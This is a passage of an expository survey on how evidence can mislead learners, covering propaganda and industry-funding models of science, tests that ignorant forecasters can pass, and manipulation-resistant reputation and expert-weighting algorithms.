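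The simulations show the same pattern. Larger studies, a larger difference between the actions and more contacts all helped the policymakers, but adding scientists often did not. In the ten-patient example, a policymaker who listens to nine scientists out of ten moves toward the correct belief, but one who listens to nine out of twenty moves away from it, because the extra scientists give the propagandist more misleading results.

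A policymaker may count a misleading result twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as a fair model of how repetition works. When they ran simulations without double counting, the propagandist was weaker but the pattern was similar. In the ten-patient example, a policymaker must hear from 79% of scientists with double counting and 44% without it.

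Slow agreement among scientists can also hurt the public. The philosopher Kevin Zollman had found in earlier simulations that sparse connections often help scientists reach the truth, because a run of unlucky results is less likely to persuade everyone at once. But when a propagandist gains ground in every round, a longer debate gives the campaign more time. In a hard case, with a success rate of 55% and five trials per study, policymakers did better when the scientists formed a fully connected network and agreed quickly. With a success rate of 70% and 20 trials per study, policymakers did better when the scientists took longer to agree.

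### Private studies and balanced reporting

The tobacco companies also paid for studies and published only the favourable ones. Weatherall and colleagues modelled this with a propagandist who runs honest experiments on B and withholds the unwelcome results. In this model, adding independent scientists always helps the policymakers, because the propagandist no longer selects from their results.

With a fixed number of patients, the propagandist does best by splitting them into the smallest possible studies. If a treatment works 55% of the time, 1,000 single-patient studies produce about 450 failures, and publishing only those makes the treatment look as though it never works. Readers would move 90 nats toward the false hypothesis, compared with 16 if each study had ten patients. Yet Weatherall and colleagues conclude that passing on other people's results is often the better tactic. A large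 community working on a hard problem produces enough misleading studies without the propagandist's funding, and nobody can dismiss them as industry research.

A journalist can have a similar but weaker effect without meaning to mislead. In another version of the model, policymakers hear only from a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round. They still approach the truth, but more slowly than if the journalist picked two results at random. With ten-patient studies and a 55% success rate, a balanced pair provides about 0.105 nats of evidence on average and a random pair 0.401, so learning takes nearly four times as long with balanced reporting.

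Weatherall and colleagues argue that the model shows the strategy could have delayed tobacco regulation, and that the historical record makes this likely. They do not claim that the model proves it did. Schöppl (2025), in *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning*, tested whether the conclusion holds in a different kind of model, in which scientists exchange arguments. One form of industry influence steered research toward uninformative experiments, and another withheld private results unless they were misleading. Schöppl concludes that industry influence remains a plausible threat even under highly optimistic assumptions about the scientists.

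### Learners who allow for the selection

The policymakers in the model follow Bayes' rule, but they treat the propagandist's results as a random sample. Their hypotheses are misspecified because they cover only the treatment and leave out how the propagandist filters results. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers might adjust their updating for filtered evidence, but leave the method for future work.

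The 1,000 patients show how much such an adjustment could recover. A reader who knows that only studies with fewer than half successes appear can use the probability of each result given that the opponent published it:

$$p(x \mid \text{published}, H) = \frac{p(x \mid H)}{P(X < n/2 \mid H)}$$

A reader who also knows how many studies were run learns from the missing ones. If the treatment succeeded only 45% of the time, about 50 of 100 small studies would have shown success rates below half. Only 26 appeared, so the 74 missing studies are strong evidence for the treatment. The table shows the average log-odds in favour of the treatment, in nats, for readers who start out thinking success rates of 55% and 45% equally likely.

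| What the reader uses | 100 studies of 10 patients | 10 studies of 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| All the studies | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Published studies, the rule and the number run | 13.6 | 11.8 |
| Published studies and the rule | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Published studies at face value | −15.9 | −1.6 |

Readers who know the rule used to select results won't be misled, but they recover little of the lost evidence. They can recover most of it if they also know how many studies were done, which they could learn from a public register that lists every study before its results are known. Outsiders may have no such list. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, 2025) points out that technology companies generate and control the data researchers need to study their products, and fund much of the research.

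A reader who suspects that the published studies were filtered can test for it. Even if the treatment succeeded only 45% of the time, 26 studies chosen at random would all show fewer than half successes only about once in 50 million times. After seeing 26 such studies, a reader who initially gave filtering one chance in a million would favour it over honest reporting by about 50 to 1. Considering this additional hypothesis defeats the attack because it predicts the published record far better than the falsehood does. The opponent could respond by also publishing some favourable studies, but that would weaken the message.

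*Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) found in simulations that suspicion delays a correct consensus when it leads learners to discount good evidence. For example, a learner who gives every study half its proper weight needs twice as many studies to reach the same odds.

### A biased source that never changes its mind

Learners can also judge a source by how well its data agree with what they already believe. *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) models doctors who choose between two drugs and share their results, while a drug company sends them data on its own product. The company's data come from a distribution with too high a success rate, which represents the many ways a company can tilt a study. No amount of contrary evidence changes what the company sends.

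If the doctors trust every source equally, they never settle permanently on the better drug. Once they all prescribe it, only the company still produces data on the inferior drug. Its reports gradually make that drug look better until a doctor tries it, and that doctor's honest results then make it look worse again. In one simulation, the better drug succeeded 51% of the time and the company's drug 50%, but the company's data exaggerated its drug's success rate by three percentage points. Six doctors in a sparse network used the better drug 42% of the time during the last 1,000 of 2,000 rounds. When every doctor was connected to every other, they used it 63% of the time, because each honest test of the company's drug reached everyone.

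Holman and Bruner next let the doctors adjust their trust. Each doctor compares a source's latest data with their own beliefs using a standard statistical test, and gives the source more weight if the difference is small and less if it is significant. With an exaggeration of eight points, doctors with fixed trust almost never used the better drug, while doctors who could adjust their trust used that drug 80% of the time. Larger exaggerations were easier to detect, and so were biases in larger studies.

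A patient company could exploit a weakness in the test. Some doctors kept listening to the company because its earlier data had already shaped their beliefs, so its later data did not surprise them. The test also measures a source's disagreement with the doctor rather than its error, so it would penalise an honest source whose results contradicted a mistaken doctor.

### Funding that multiplies a method

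A company can shift a scientific consensus even if every scientist is honest and publishes everything. Holman and Bruner (2017) argue this in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, using the history of anti-arrhythmic drugs, which suppress irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats often precede fatal heart attacks, so many cardiologists expected the drugs to save lives.

Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could be dangerous and that most patients needed no treatment. His group judged drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to measure. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who used the faster method. When Winkle found a possibly deadly side effect and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth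 held the same views before and after he received industry money, and he later chaired a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs.

By the mid-1980s, even researchers without industry funding usually measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. Then a large randomised trial counted deaths and reported in 1989 that the drugs increased them. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

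Large studies do not prevent this error, because a trial that measures the wrong outcome on 100,000 patients just gives a more precise wrong answer. Ville's inequality does not help either, because a doctor who treats steadier heartbeats as a sign of survival assigns the wrong probabilities to the data, even if they see all of it.

In Holman and Bruner's model, 20 scientists compare no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, with a drug that succeeds 45% of the time. Each scientist's method has its own bias, so some methods make the drug look better than it is. The scientists run between 50 and 100 trials per round and update on one another's results. Each round, there is a 2% chance that one of them leaves and a newcomer takes their place. The newcomer copies an existing scientist's method, and is more likely to copy scientists who run more trials.

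Industry gives extra trials to anyone whose method shows the drug succeeding more than 48% of the time. If five of the 20 qualify and receive 100 extra trials each, while everyone runs 75 trials of their own, the five run 875 of the 2,000 trials. Newcomers therefore copy the five's methods 44% of the time, although the five are a quarter of the community. This is a form of the replicator dynamics from the first section, with productivity instead of likelihood as the measure of fitness. Methods that attract money spread, and they may forecast survival badly.

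In the simulations, even modest funding made the community less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding made it even less likely. This happened only when methods varied, because otherwise industry had nothing to choose from. Varied methods made the community less reliable even without funding.

Funding from an independent agency made matters worse if the agency rewarded productivity. Its threshold for funding was 75 trials per round, so a scientist who ran 60 and got industry money for 20 more also qualified for public money. The community did much better when the agency ignored industry-funded trials.

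### Criticisms and a lottery

In Holman and Bruner's model, industry knows exactly how biased each scientist's method is. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that nobody has this information, including the scientists themselves. In their model, industry learns whom to fund from each scientist's results. Industry can still overturn the consensus, and can do so more easily when methods are more varied.

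They also doubt that an agency could ignore industry-funded work, since funding disclosures are often incomplete. In their simulations, an agency counteracted the bias by funding scientists at random, without needing to know who else was paying them. A lottery addresses the cause of the bias because it gives no advantage to scientists who have already run more trials.

The evidence they survey on clinical research fits selection by funding better than fraud. Industry-sponsored studies are significantly more likely to favour the sponsor, yet reviewers who check their methods find them at least as sound as independent studies. But unpublished negative results and poorly chosen comparison drugs could also produce this pattern.

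Industry can also fund accurate research on a different question. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) describes how Coca-Cola paid for and publicised research on exercise and obesity, and how tobacco companies promoted work on asbestos and air pollution as causes of lung disease. These causes are real, but evidence for one cause of a harm can lower a reader's belief in another.

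For example, suppose that heavy soda drinking and inactivity are each enough to make obesity common in a town, and that nothing else does. Each has an independent prior probability of 50%. Once a reader learns that obesity is common, the probability of heavy soda drinking rises to 67%. If a company then proves that the town is inactive, that probability falls back to 50%. The reader has made no mistake, but if the town does drink a lot of soda, a true and relevant finding has moved the reader away from the truth.

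Checking for false data or missing studies would not catch this, because the company has changed only which question receives attention. Northeastern Global News reports that O'Connor and Freeborn propose remedies including distributing industry money by lottery and requiring companies to declare their products' harms whenever they publicise research they have funded.

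## Forecasters who pass accuracy tests without knowledge

Even when nobody alters, deletes or selects evidence, a forecaster who knows nothing can deceive an audience by choosing forecasts that will pass whatever test it applies. A common test is calibration, which checks whether events given probability $p$ happen in about a fraction $p$ of cases. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) quote Philip Tetlock's results from testing political and economic pundits this way. Between 1985 and 2005, optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that occurred 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that occurred 12% of the time.

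### The calibration test

Suppose a forecaster announces a chance of rain every day for $T$ days. Let $n(p)$ be the number of days with forecast $p$, and $\bar a(p)$ the share of those days on which it rained. The calibration error is the average gap between the two:

$$K = \sum_p \frac{n(p)}{T}\,\big|\bar a(p) - p\big|$$

A forecaster can have a low calibration error without knowing much. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates correctly between 100% and 0%, another says 50% every day, and both have a calibration error of zero. A third forecaster who alternated correctly between 90% and 10% would be far more useful than the second but would have an error of 10 percentage points.

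If a forecaster follows a fixed rule, an adversary who controls the weather can defeat them with Putnam's method of always producing the outcome the forecaster considers less likely. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains that the calibration error is then at least 50%. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who randomises can bring the error as close to zero as desired on every sequence, provided the adversary must choose each day's weather before seeing the forecaster's random choice.

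In an earlier section, randomising did not help the learner predict a sequence built to defeat it. Calibration is a weaker goal, since a forecaster can achieve it without predicting any single day better than a guess would.

### One strategy for every sequence

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, proves the result by treating the test as a game between a forecaster, who wants a low calibration error, and a "rainmaker", who wants a high one. The forecaster may use only $N$ evenly spaced probabilities. The proof has four steps:

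1. Suppose the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, including the odds of any random choices. Each day, the forecaster can work out the chance of rain and announce the nearest allowed probability. Rounding adds at most $1/(2N)$ to the error.
2. The share of rainy days will differ from the true chances by luck. This adds at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{N/T}$ on average, which is no more than $1/(2N)$ once $T$ reaches $N^3$.
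3. The forecaster can therefore keep the expected error to $1/N$ against any strategy known in advance.
4. John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to games with finitely many options in which both players may randomise. It implies that a player who can secure a result against each opposing strategy separately also has a single strategy that secures it against all of them.

Reaching an expected error of 10% therefore takes 1,000 days, and reaching 1% takes a million. The last step resembles a fallacy, which Hart illustrates by inferring from "every child has a mother" that one woman is the mother of all children. Several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the editors thought the result could not be true, and the paper was published seven years after its first version.

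A tester can look for patterns that the basic test misses. If the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry days, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall and on odd and even days separately, but it fails a check on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra later showed, however, that a single forecasting scheme can pass any countable list of such checks, including every check that a computer program could carry out. In their survey, Foster and Vohra explain that this only guarantees that the forecasts will eventually agree with the past record, not that they will agree with what happens next.

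### Why other tests fail too

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that the problem extends beyond calibration tests. Suppose a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who reports the true probabilities has at least a $1-\varepsilon$ chance of passing, whatever process produces the data. Then someone who knows the test but nothing about the data has a randomised strategy that passes with at least the same probability on every sequence.

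The proof uses the same kind of game. If the rainmaker chooses at random among several processes, the result is itself a process with definite probabilities. A forecaster who knew those probabilities could report them and pass the test, as a true expert would. The minimax argument then gives a single strategy that works against every process.

According to Foster and Vohra, keeping the test secret does not stop a forecaster without knowledge from passing, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones. The theorem's other assumptions matter more.

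If a test has no deadline, the tester can demand more from the forecaster, such as the chance of rain on Friday if Thursday is wet and the chance if Thursday is dry, although Thursday will be only one of these. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that is unlikely to reject the true process and that no ignorant strategist can be sure of passing. *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) had found that tests of this kind must use forecasts conditional on data not yet observed when the forecaster fails. One version of such a test rejects a false expert after finitely many days, but the wait can be extremely long and depends on the forecaster's strategy.

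To tell informed forecasters from ignorant ones, a tester needs to drop the deadline and also ask for these conditional forecasts. Even a complete theory covering every possible future isn't enough if the test has a deadline. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) proves that, for all tests of the standard mathematical (Borel) kind, an infinite record isn't enough without the conditional forecasts.

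Passing an accuracy test without knowledge may take an impractical amount of computing power. Fortnow and Vohra devised a test in which the data encode a large number followed by its factors. A forecaster fails if the correct factors appear and it had not given them a high probability. A forecaster who knows the process passes easily, but one who doesn't would have to factor large numbers, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

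A tester can drop the assumption that every process is possible and rule some out in advance. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) requires the expert to name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. This test works when the process is one that a forecaster can learn from data. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) gives a test that works for processes in which the order of the results does not affect their probability. It uses only next-day forecasts but needs an infinite record.

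The theorem also concerns a forecaster who faces the test alone.

### Cross-calibration

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, extend the calibration test to several forecasters:

1. The tester divides the range from 0 to 1 into at least five equal intervals.
2. Every day, all the forecasters simultaneously name the interval that they think contains the chance of rain.
3. The tester groups the days by the combination of intervals named.
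4. A forecaster passes if, in every combination that keeps recurring, the share of rainy days settles inside the interval which that forecaster named.

Suppose the chance of rain is 90% on half of all days and 10% on the rest, in random order. An informed forecaster knows which kind of day it is, while an uninformed one always says 50%. A typical record of 1,000 days would look like this:

| Informed forecaster | Uninformed forecaster | Days | Rainy days | Share |
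|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 40–60% | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| 0–20% | 40–60% | 500 | 50 | 10% |

The uninformed forecaster passes when tested alone, because it rained on 500 of the 1,000 days, but fails in both rows when tested alongside the informed forecaster.

An informed forecaster passes with probability 1 whatever the others do. The others must forecast before the weather is known, so among days with the same chance of rain, their forecasts cannot separate the rainy days from the dry ones. A false expert can pass alongside an informed one only by naming the same interval or an adjacent one on all but finitely many days.

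The forecasters have to speak simultaneously because a false expert who heard the informed one first could copy the forecast. *Calibeating* (2022) shows that a forecaster who speaks second can do even better than copying if the rival is miscalibrated. Without knowing anything about the weather, the second speaker can be calibrated and have an average squared error lower than the rival's by roughly the rival's calibration error.

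### A small set that may contain the truth

Feinberg and Stewart prove that, for any strategy a false expert might use, the processes under which it has any chance of passing form a "category one" set. This is a union of countably many "nowhere dense" sets, each of which is full of gaps at every scale. Knowing the probabilities a process gives to all events up to some date, however late, is never enough to establish that the process belongs to a particular nowhere dense set.

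Topological smallness doesn't measure how likely the processes are. If the process is a fair coin, someone who always says 50% will pass the test along with an informed expert. The processes that allow this form a topologically small set, but a tester may encounter fair coins often. The sequences in which the share of heads converges to one half also form a topologically small (category one) set, yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1.

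Stewart (2009) points out in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* that every prior gives probability 1 to some topologically small set of processes, so a Bayesian tester is always certain that the truth lies in such a set. Feinberg and Stewart measure size by topological category because no uniform probability distribution over all processes exists to serve as a neutral measure. Their result rules out a strategy that works everywhere, but a forecaster could still succeed through a lucky or well-informed guess about which processes are common.

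### When no forecaster is informed

An ignorant forecaster who knows the other forecasters' strategies can still pass the cross-calibration test on every sequence if the others are ignorant too. Feinberg and Stewart therefore propose a stricter version whose intervals do not share boundaries. No two ignorant forecasters can both pass this version, except on a topologically small set of sequences, but a single forecaster who passes may still be ignorant.

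A true expert sometimes fails the stricter test. Suppose the chance of rain is always slightly below 20% but approaches it rapidly. The expert correctly names the interval below 20%, but the share of rainy days settles at exactly 20%, which belongs to the next interval. Such failures seem hard to avoid. Foster and Vohra report another result by Olszewski and Sandroni, that several ignorant forecasters can, without coordinating, each pass a comparative test designed to select a forecaster who knows the truth.

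Ignorant forecasters can also defeat the stricter test by sharing their random choices. They can then act as one person, so they pass or fail together.

### Comparing likelihoods

*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a simpler comparison between two forecasters. The tester starts with equal priors on the two, updates by Bayes' rule, and selects whichever forecaster gave the whole record of outcomes the higher probability.

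If one forecaster reports the true probabilities, Ville's inequality limits the chance that an ignorant rival ever builds a large lead, even with a randomised strategy. In the rain example, the informed forecaster gains an average of 0.368 nats a day on the one who says 50%, which amounts to odds of about 40 to 1 after ten days.

The comparison is unreliable when the ignorant forecaster is close to the truth. After 1,000 flips of a fair coin, someone who always gives heads a probability of 0.6 has less than a 0.1% chance of being ahead of someone who says 0.5. For someone who says 0.51, the chance is about 36%. A tester who mistakenly selects the 0.51 forecaster loses little accuracy, because the two forecasts are nearly the same. Al-Najjar and Weinstein can therefore guarantee any desired precision within a fixed time. An ignorant forecaster is unlikely to be selected unless their forecasts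 were close to the truth on all but a limited number of days. Feinberg and Stewart's test also works in finite time, but the time needed has no upper limit and may depend on the false expert's strategy and the true process.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why an informed rival reverses the impossibility result. In the rain example, a daily coin toss could set the chance of rain at 90% or 10%. For someone who cannot see the toss, the chance of rain is 50%, so a tester who hears only that forecast has no reason to reject it. An informed forecaster sees the toss and predicts 90% or 10%, and comparing the two forecasters shows the tester how much information the uninformed one lacks.

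If neither forecaster is informed, the likelihood comparison gives no warning. It still ranks them, and the winner may be an ignorant strategist.

### The tester as a competitor

A tester without an informed rival to call on can supply a competing forecast. In Stewart's test, the tester has a prior over the possible processes and forecasts by updating it. The expert passes by meeting two conditions:

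- The likelihood ratio of the expert's forecasts to the tester's eventually stays above 1 by some margin.
- The squared differences between their daily forecasts add up to infinity, so the expert's forecasts do not approach the tester's too quickly.

Without the second condition, a false expert could get ahead by luck and then keep that lead forever by copying the tester's forecasts. For example, if the tester gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip and the false expert gives it 0.6, the false expert leads by 1.2 to 1 when the coin lands heads. With both conditions, the tester's prior assigns zero probability to a false expert passing, even one who knows that prior.

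True experts can fail only when the tester's own forecasts approach the true probabilities quickly, in which case the tester has little need of an expert. In Stewart's example, the tester knows that the data come from a coin and considers every bias equally likely. The tester's forecast for heads is then the number of heads so far plus 1, divided by the number of flips so far plus 2. This forecast approaches the true bias slowly enough that a true expert passes with probability 1. The expert's lead also grows very slowly, and is only about 25 to 1 after 1,000 flips of a fair coin with 500 heads.

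Not every prior works. If the tester considers only two processes, for example, a false expert can pass about half the time by picking one. Stewart also questions whether a true expert should have to pass on every conceivable process, as the impossibility results require. In his view, that requirement makes sense only if the tester is extremely averse to uncertainty about which process is at work.

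### Restricting the admissible theories

Stewart's test needs an unlimited record. In *Testable forecasts*, Pomatto (2021) asks when a test with a deadline can work if the tester accepts only theories from a specified class. He calls a class testable if some such test meets two conditions. It must almost always pass true experts, and any strategy an ignorant forecaster might use must be almost certain to fail it under at least one process in the class.

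His example of a failed test shows why the restriction matters. Suppose a forecaster passes by giving the observed sequence of ten coin flips a higher probability than a fixed benchmark does. A fair-coin benchmark gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences the same probability. The forecaster picks one sequence at random, gives it a probability of zero, and spreads the probability evenly over the other 1,023. Each of those now has a slightly higher probability than under the benchmark, so the forecaster has a 99.9% chance of passing. Requiring a larger margin over the benchmark would stop this trick, but a true expert would then fail whenever the real process was close to the benchmark.

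If the tester accepts only coins with a fixed bias, the forecaster cannot submit this peculiar theory. Pomatto proves that a class is testable exactly when some prior over it (or over its limits) has an average forecast that is almost perfectly distinguishable from every theory in the class. In symbols, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there must be a prior whose average $\bar Q$ satisfies

$$\|\bar Q - P\| \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } P \text{ in the class,}$$

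where the distance is total variation. The tester then uses $\bar Q$ as the benchmark.

A uniform prior over a coin's bias gives each possible number of heads in 1,000 flips a probability of 1/1,001. Someone who says that the coin is fair passes the test by beating this benchmark if 460 to 540 flips land heads. A forecaster who knows that the coin is fair passes about 99% of the time. If the bias is instead drawn uniformly at random, someone who guesses that the coin is fair passes with probability 81/1,001, or 8%, and no other guess does better. Randomising only averages over guesses, so for every strategy that uses no knowledge of the bias, there is at least one bias under which it passes at most 8% of the time. With 100,000 flips, this limit falls to about 1%.

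To be testable, a class of theories must be narrow enough to exclude the average of its own members, but varied enough that a guess is usually wrong. Narrowing it further can therefore make testing harder. If the tester knows that a coin is either fair or has a 0.8 chance of heads, a forecaster who picks one of the two at random is right half the time. Pomatto shows that the class of all Markov processes, in which the next result depends only on the current one, is testable. A class is not testable if all its members lie within a fixed Kullback-Leibler divergence of one member, because their averages stay too close to that member for a test to separate them reliably.

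This protection works only if the tester's prior knowledge is correct. If that knowledge is wrong, an informed expert whose true theory lies outside the class fails before any data arrive.

### An informed rival and an honest record

If one of the competing forecasters is informed, the tester doesn't have to restrict the theories in advance. The tester doesn't need to know which forecaster is informed or what the true process looks like, because the informed forecaster's predictions show where the ignorant ones go wrong. This doesn't work if all the forecasters are ignorant, however many there are. The informed forecaster must also report honestly, and someone trying to win a contest may have reason not to.

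The outcomes must be genuine too. In the rain example, an attacker can put the constant forecast of 50% ahead in the likelihood comparison by reversing 168 of the 1,000 results, all on days when the informed forecaster was right. If the tester applies cross-calibration to the same 1,000 days, 51 reversals in one row make the informed forecaster fail, but the uninformed one passes only after 300. Between those two points, both fail. An informed forecaster would almost certainly have passed on a long and honest record, so when both fail, the tester can infer that either nobody was informed or someone has altered the results.

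## Raters and experts who earn trust and then mislead

The comparisons in the previous section identify an informed forecaster only if that forecaster reports honestly. An informed forecaster may instead report the truth until others rely on them, and then lie. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) traces this problem to economic models of repeated games, in which a player may profit from being seen as a different type of player.

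Recommender systems, which use some people's ratings to predict what others will like, are an obvious target for manipulation. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami mention a side market in which people paid for favourable ratings on the article site Digg. An attacker can often open many fake accounts, known as sybils, which may outnumber the genuine users.

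### The influence limiter

In *The influence limiter*, Resnick and Sami (2007) designed a method that caps the damage a fixed number of sybils can do, whatever share of the other raters is honest. The method recommends items to one person, the target, and revises its forecast of the target's opinion whenever someone else rates an item. If the target later rates the same item, the system can check whether each earlier rating moved the forecast toward or away from the target's opinion.

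Suppose forecasts lie between 0 and 1, and the system measures their squared error. Each account has a reputation $R$, and a version of the method has three steps:

1. A new account starts with a reputation of $c/n$, where $n$ is the number of sybils the system must withstand and $c$ is the total damage it will accept from them.
2. When the account rates an item, the recommender's usual formula proposes changing the forecast from $p$ to $q$. The system moves only part of the way, to $p' = (1-\beta)p + \beta q$, where $\beta$ is the smaller of $R$ and 1.
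3. When the target's opinion $y$ arrives (1 for a liked item, 0 for a disliked one), the account's reputation changes by $\beta\,[(p-y)^2 - (q-y)^2]$.

A reputation can never become negative, because the bracket is at least −1 and $\beta$ is at most $R$. Squared error is also convex, so the error of the compromise $p'$ is no larger than the weighted average of the errors of $p$ and $q$. Rearranging that inequality gives

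$$(p-y)^2 - (p'-y)^2 \;\ge\; \beta\,\big[(p-y)^2 - (q-y)^2\big]$$

The left-hand side is the actual improvement from the rating, and the right-hand side is the change in reputation. Summed over all of an account's ratings, the improvement is at least the account's final reputation minus $c/n$, and therefore at least $-c/n$. So each account can do net damage of at most $c/n$, and $n$ accounts together can do at most $c$.

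Suppose the system allows ten sybils to do total damage of 1, so each account starts with a reputation of 0.1. One attacker rates two items honestly and then praises a third that the target will dislike. The forecast is 0.5 before each rating, and the attacker always proposes raising it to 1.

| Rating | New forecast | Target's opinion | Change in squared error | Reputation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
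| Honest | 0.550 | Liked | −0.048 | 0.125 |
| Honest | 0.563 | Liked | −0.059 | 0.156 |
| False | 0.578 | Disliked | +0.084 | 0.039 |

The attacker loses three quarters of its reputation by lying, and the three ratings together still make the forecasts slightly more accurate. According to Resnick and Sami, a rater who wants as much influence as possible should rate honestly.

However, the guarantee counts all errors equally. An attacker could build a reputation on cheap films and use it to promote one expensive product. The total error would stay low, but the target would lose money. The guarantee also covers only the immediate effect of each rating. A false rating may distort the forecasts that the recommender computes from later, honest ratings, and an attacker who knows the formula can plan for this. Resnick and Sami left this problem open.

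### What honest raters lose

The system also limits honest newcomers' influence, because it cannot yet distinguish them from sybils. Suppose an honest rater always proposes the right answer, the forecast beforehand is always 0.5, and the system accepts total damage of 1. Each rating raises the rater's reputation by 25%, so the rater needs 21 ratings to gain full influence if the system must withstand 100 sybils, and 42 if it must withstand 10,000. Compared with trusting the rater from the start, the total extra squared error is 3.6 for 100 sybils, 8.8 for 10,000 and 13.9 for a million, so each hundredfold increase adds about 5.

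Resnick and Sami prove that their system discards information of order at most $\log(n/c)$ from each honest rater, and that any equally robust system must discard this much in the worst case. The loss is unavoidable because a lucky guesser looks like an expert. If 1,024 sybils guess at random whether the target will like each item, on average one of them gets the first ten right. A system that fully trusts anyone with ten correct ratings would trust that sybil, and every doubling of the number of sybils makes one more correct rating uninformative. A robust system therefore has to ignore every rater if the attacker can create unlimited accounts.

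The same logarithm appeared in the regret of a Bayesian mixture. Regret combines the harm from believing liars with the loss from doubting honest people. Resnick and Sami treat the two separately and prioritize limiting the harm, because an attacker who can do little damage has little reason to attack.

### Trust among users who trade favours

Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, studies a community whose users deal with one another directly. In his main example, two users meet at random in each round, and one can do the other a favour worth $1+\varepsilon$ on average, at a loss of 1 to themselves. The actual benefit is either 0 or a larger amount $\rho$. If the recipient reports no benefit, other users cannot tell whether the giver did the favour and it failed, the giver never did it, or the recipient is lying.

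Christiano's protocol gives each pair of users a probability of interacting, which starts at 1. After every round, a learning algorithm looks for groups whose members would have done better by dealing more with each other and less with outsiders, and shifts the probabilities slightly that way. The protocol also keeps a ledger of who owes favours to the community. In simpler versions of the ledger, manipulators could do harm by doing too many favours and hoarding the currency they earned, so that honest users ran short of it and stopped helping each other.

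The guarantee compares the total payoff of a group of honest users with what its members would have earned by dealing only with one another. With $N$ users and $T$ rounds, the shortfall is at most order $\rho\,(NT^2)^{1/3}$, so if there are $k$ rounds per user, each dishonest user reduces the group's payoff by at most order $\rho k^{2/3}$. The bound holds for every honest group at once, even if most users are coordinated manipulators. Christiano also proves that a loss of order $\rho k^{1/2}$ per dishonest user is unavoidable, because honest users need that much experience to identify the others statistically.

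The bound may take a long time to become useful. If a share $\alpha$ of the users is honest, it guarantees each of them an average payoff of about $\alpha\varepsilon k - \rho k^{2/3}/\alpha$, up to an unstated constant in the second term. If that constant is 1, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\rho = 2$, the guaranteed payoff becomes positive after about 4,100 rounds per user when half the users are honest, and after 64 million when only a tenth are.

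The two systems also treat newcomers differently. The influence limiter gives a new account almost no trust, which mainly burdens honest newcomers. Christiano's protocol treats everyone as trustworthy at first, which lets honest strangers cooperate at once but lets every new false identity do some damage before the protocol excludes it. Christiano assumes that identities can be verified and notes that the protocol gives honest users no incentive to follow it.

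### An expert who knows the algorithm

A learner using multiplicative weights also gives experts more influence as their records improve. In *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020) study a learner with two experts. One is honest and predicts each yes-or-no outcome correctly with probability $\mu$. The other knows each outcome in advance, sees all past predictions and weights, and tries to maximise the learner's loss. The learner's forecast is the weighted average of the two predictions, and its loss is the distance between that forecast and the outcome.

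An expert who lies all the time soon has no weight. The malicious expert does better by waiting for the honest one to make mistakes. Suppose $\mu = 0.8$, both experts start with a weight of one half, and the learner multiplies the weight of an expert who is wrong by 0.5 before rescaling. The malicious expert follows a simple rule:

- At a weight of one half, it lies. If the honest expert is right, the malicious expert's weight falls to one third. If both are wrong, nothing changes.
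- At a weight of one third, it tells the truth. If the honest expert is wrong, the malicious expert's weight returns to one half. If both are right, nothing changes.

In the long run, the malicious expert spends 20% of the rounds at the higher weight and 80% at the lower one. The learner's average loss is 0.6 in the first kind of round and 0.133 in the second, or 0.227 overall. Following the honest expert alone would have given an average loss of 0.2. The malicious expert lies in 20% of rounds, so it is as accurate as the honest expert, but it does extra damage because it lies when its weight is high.

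If $\rho$ is the malicious expert's weight before a successful lie and $\rho'$ its weight afterwards, the average loss under this strategy is

$$1-\mu+\mu(1-\mu)(\rho-\rho')$$

Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no strategy can push the long-run average above $1-\mu^2$, which is 0.36 in the example. The formula would give this value if the expert's weight could swing all the way between 1 and 0. The attacker gains only by reacting to events, since a malicious expert who must choose all its lies in advance cannot raise the long-run average above $1-\mu$, a result that Bayraktar and colleagues attribute to *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020).

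They conclude that multiplicative weights cannot resist a malicious expert, but this applies to a learner that reacts equally strongly however long the contest lasts. If the step size shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$, the weights swing less and the average loss returns to $1-\mu$. Over 10,000 rounds, the total expected loss is at most about 2,118, compared with roughly 2,267 for the learner in the example.

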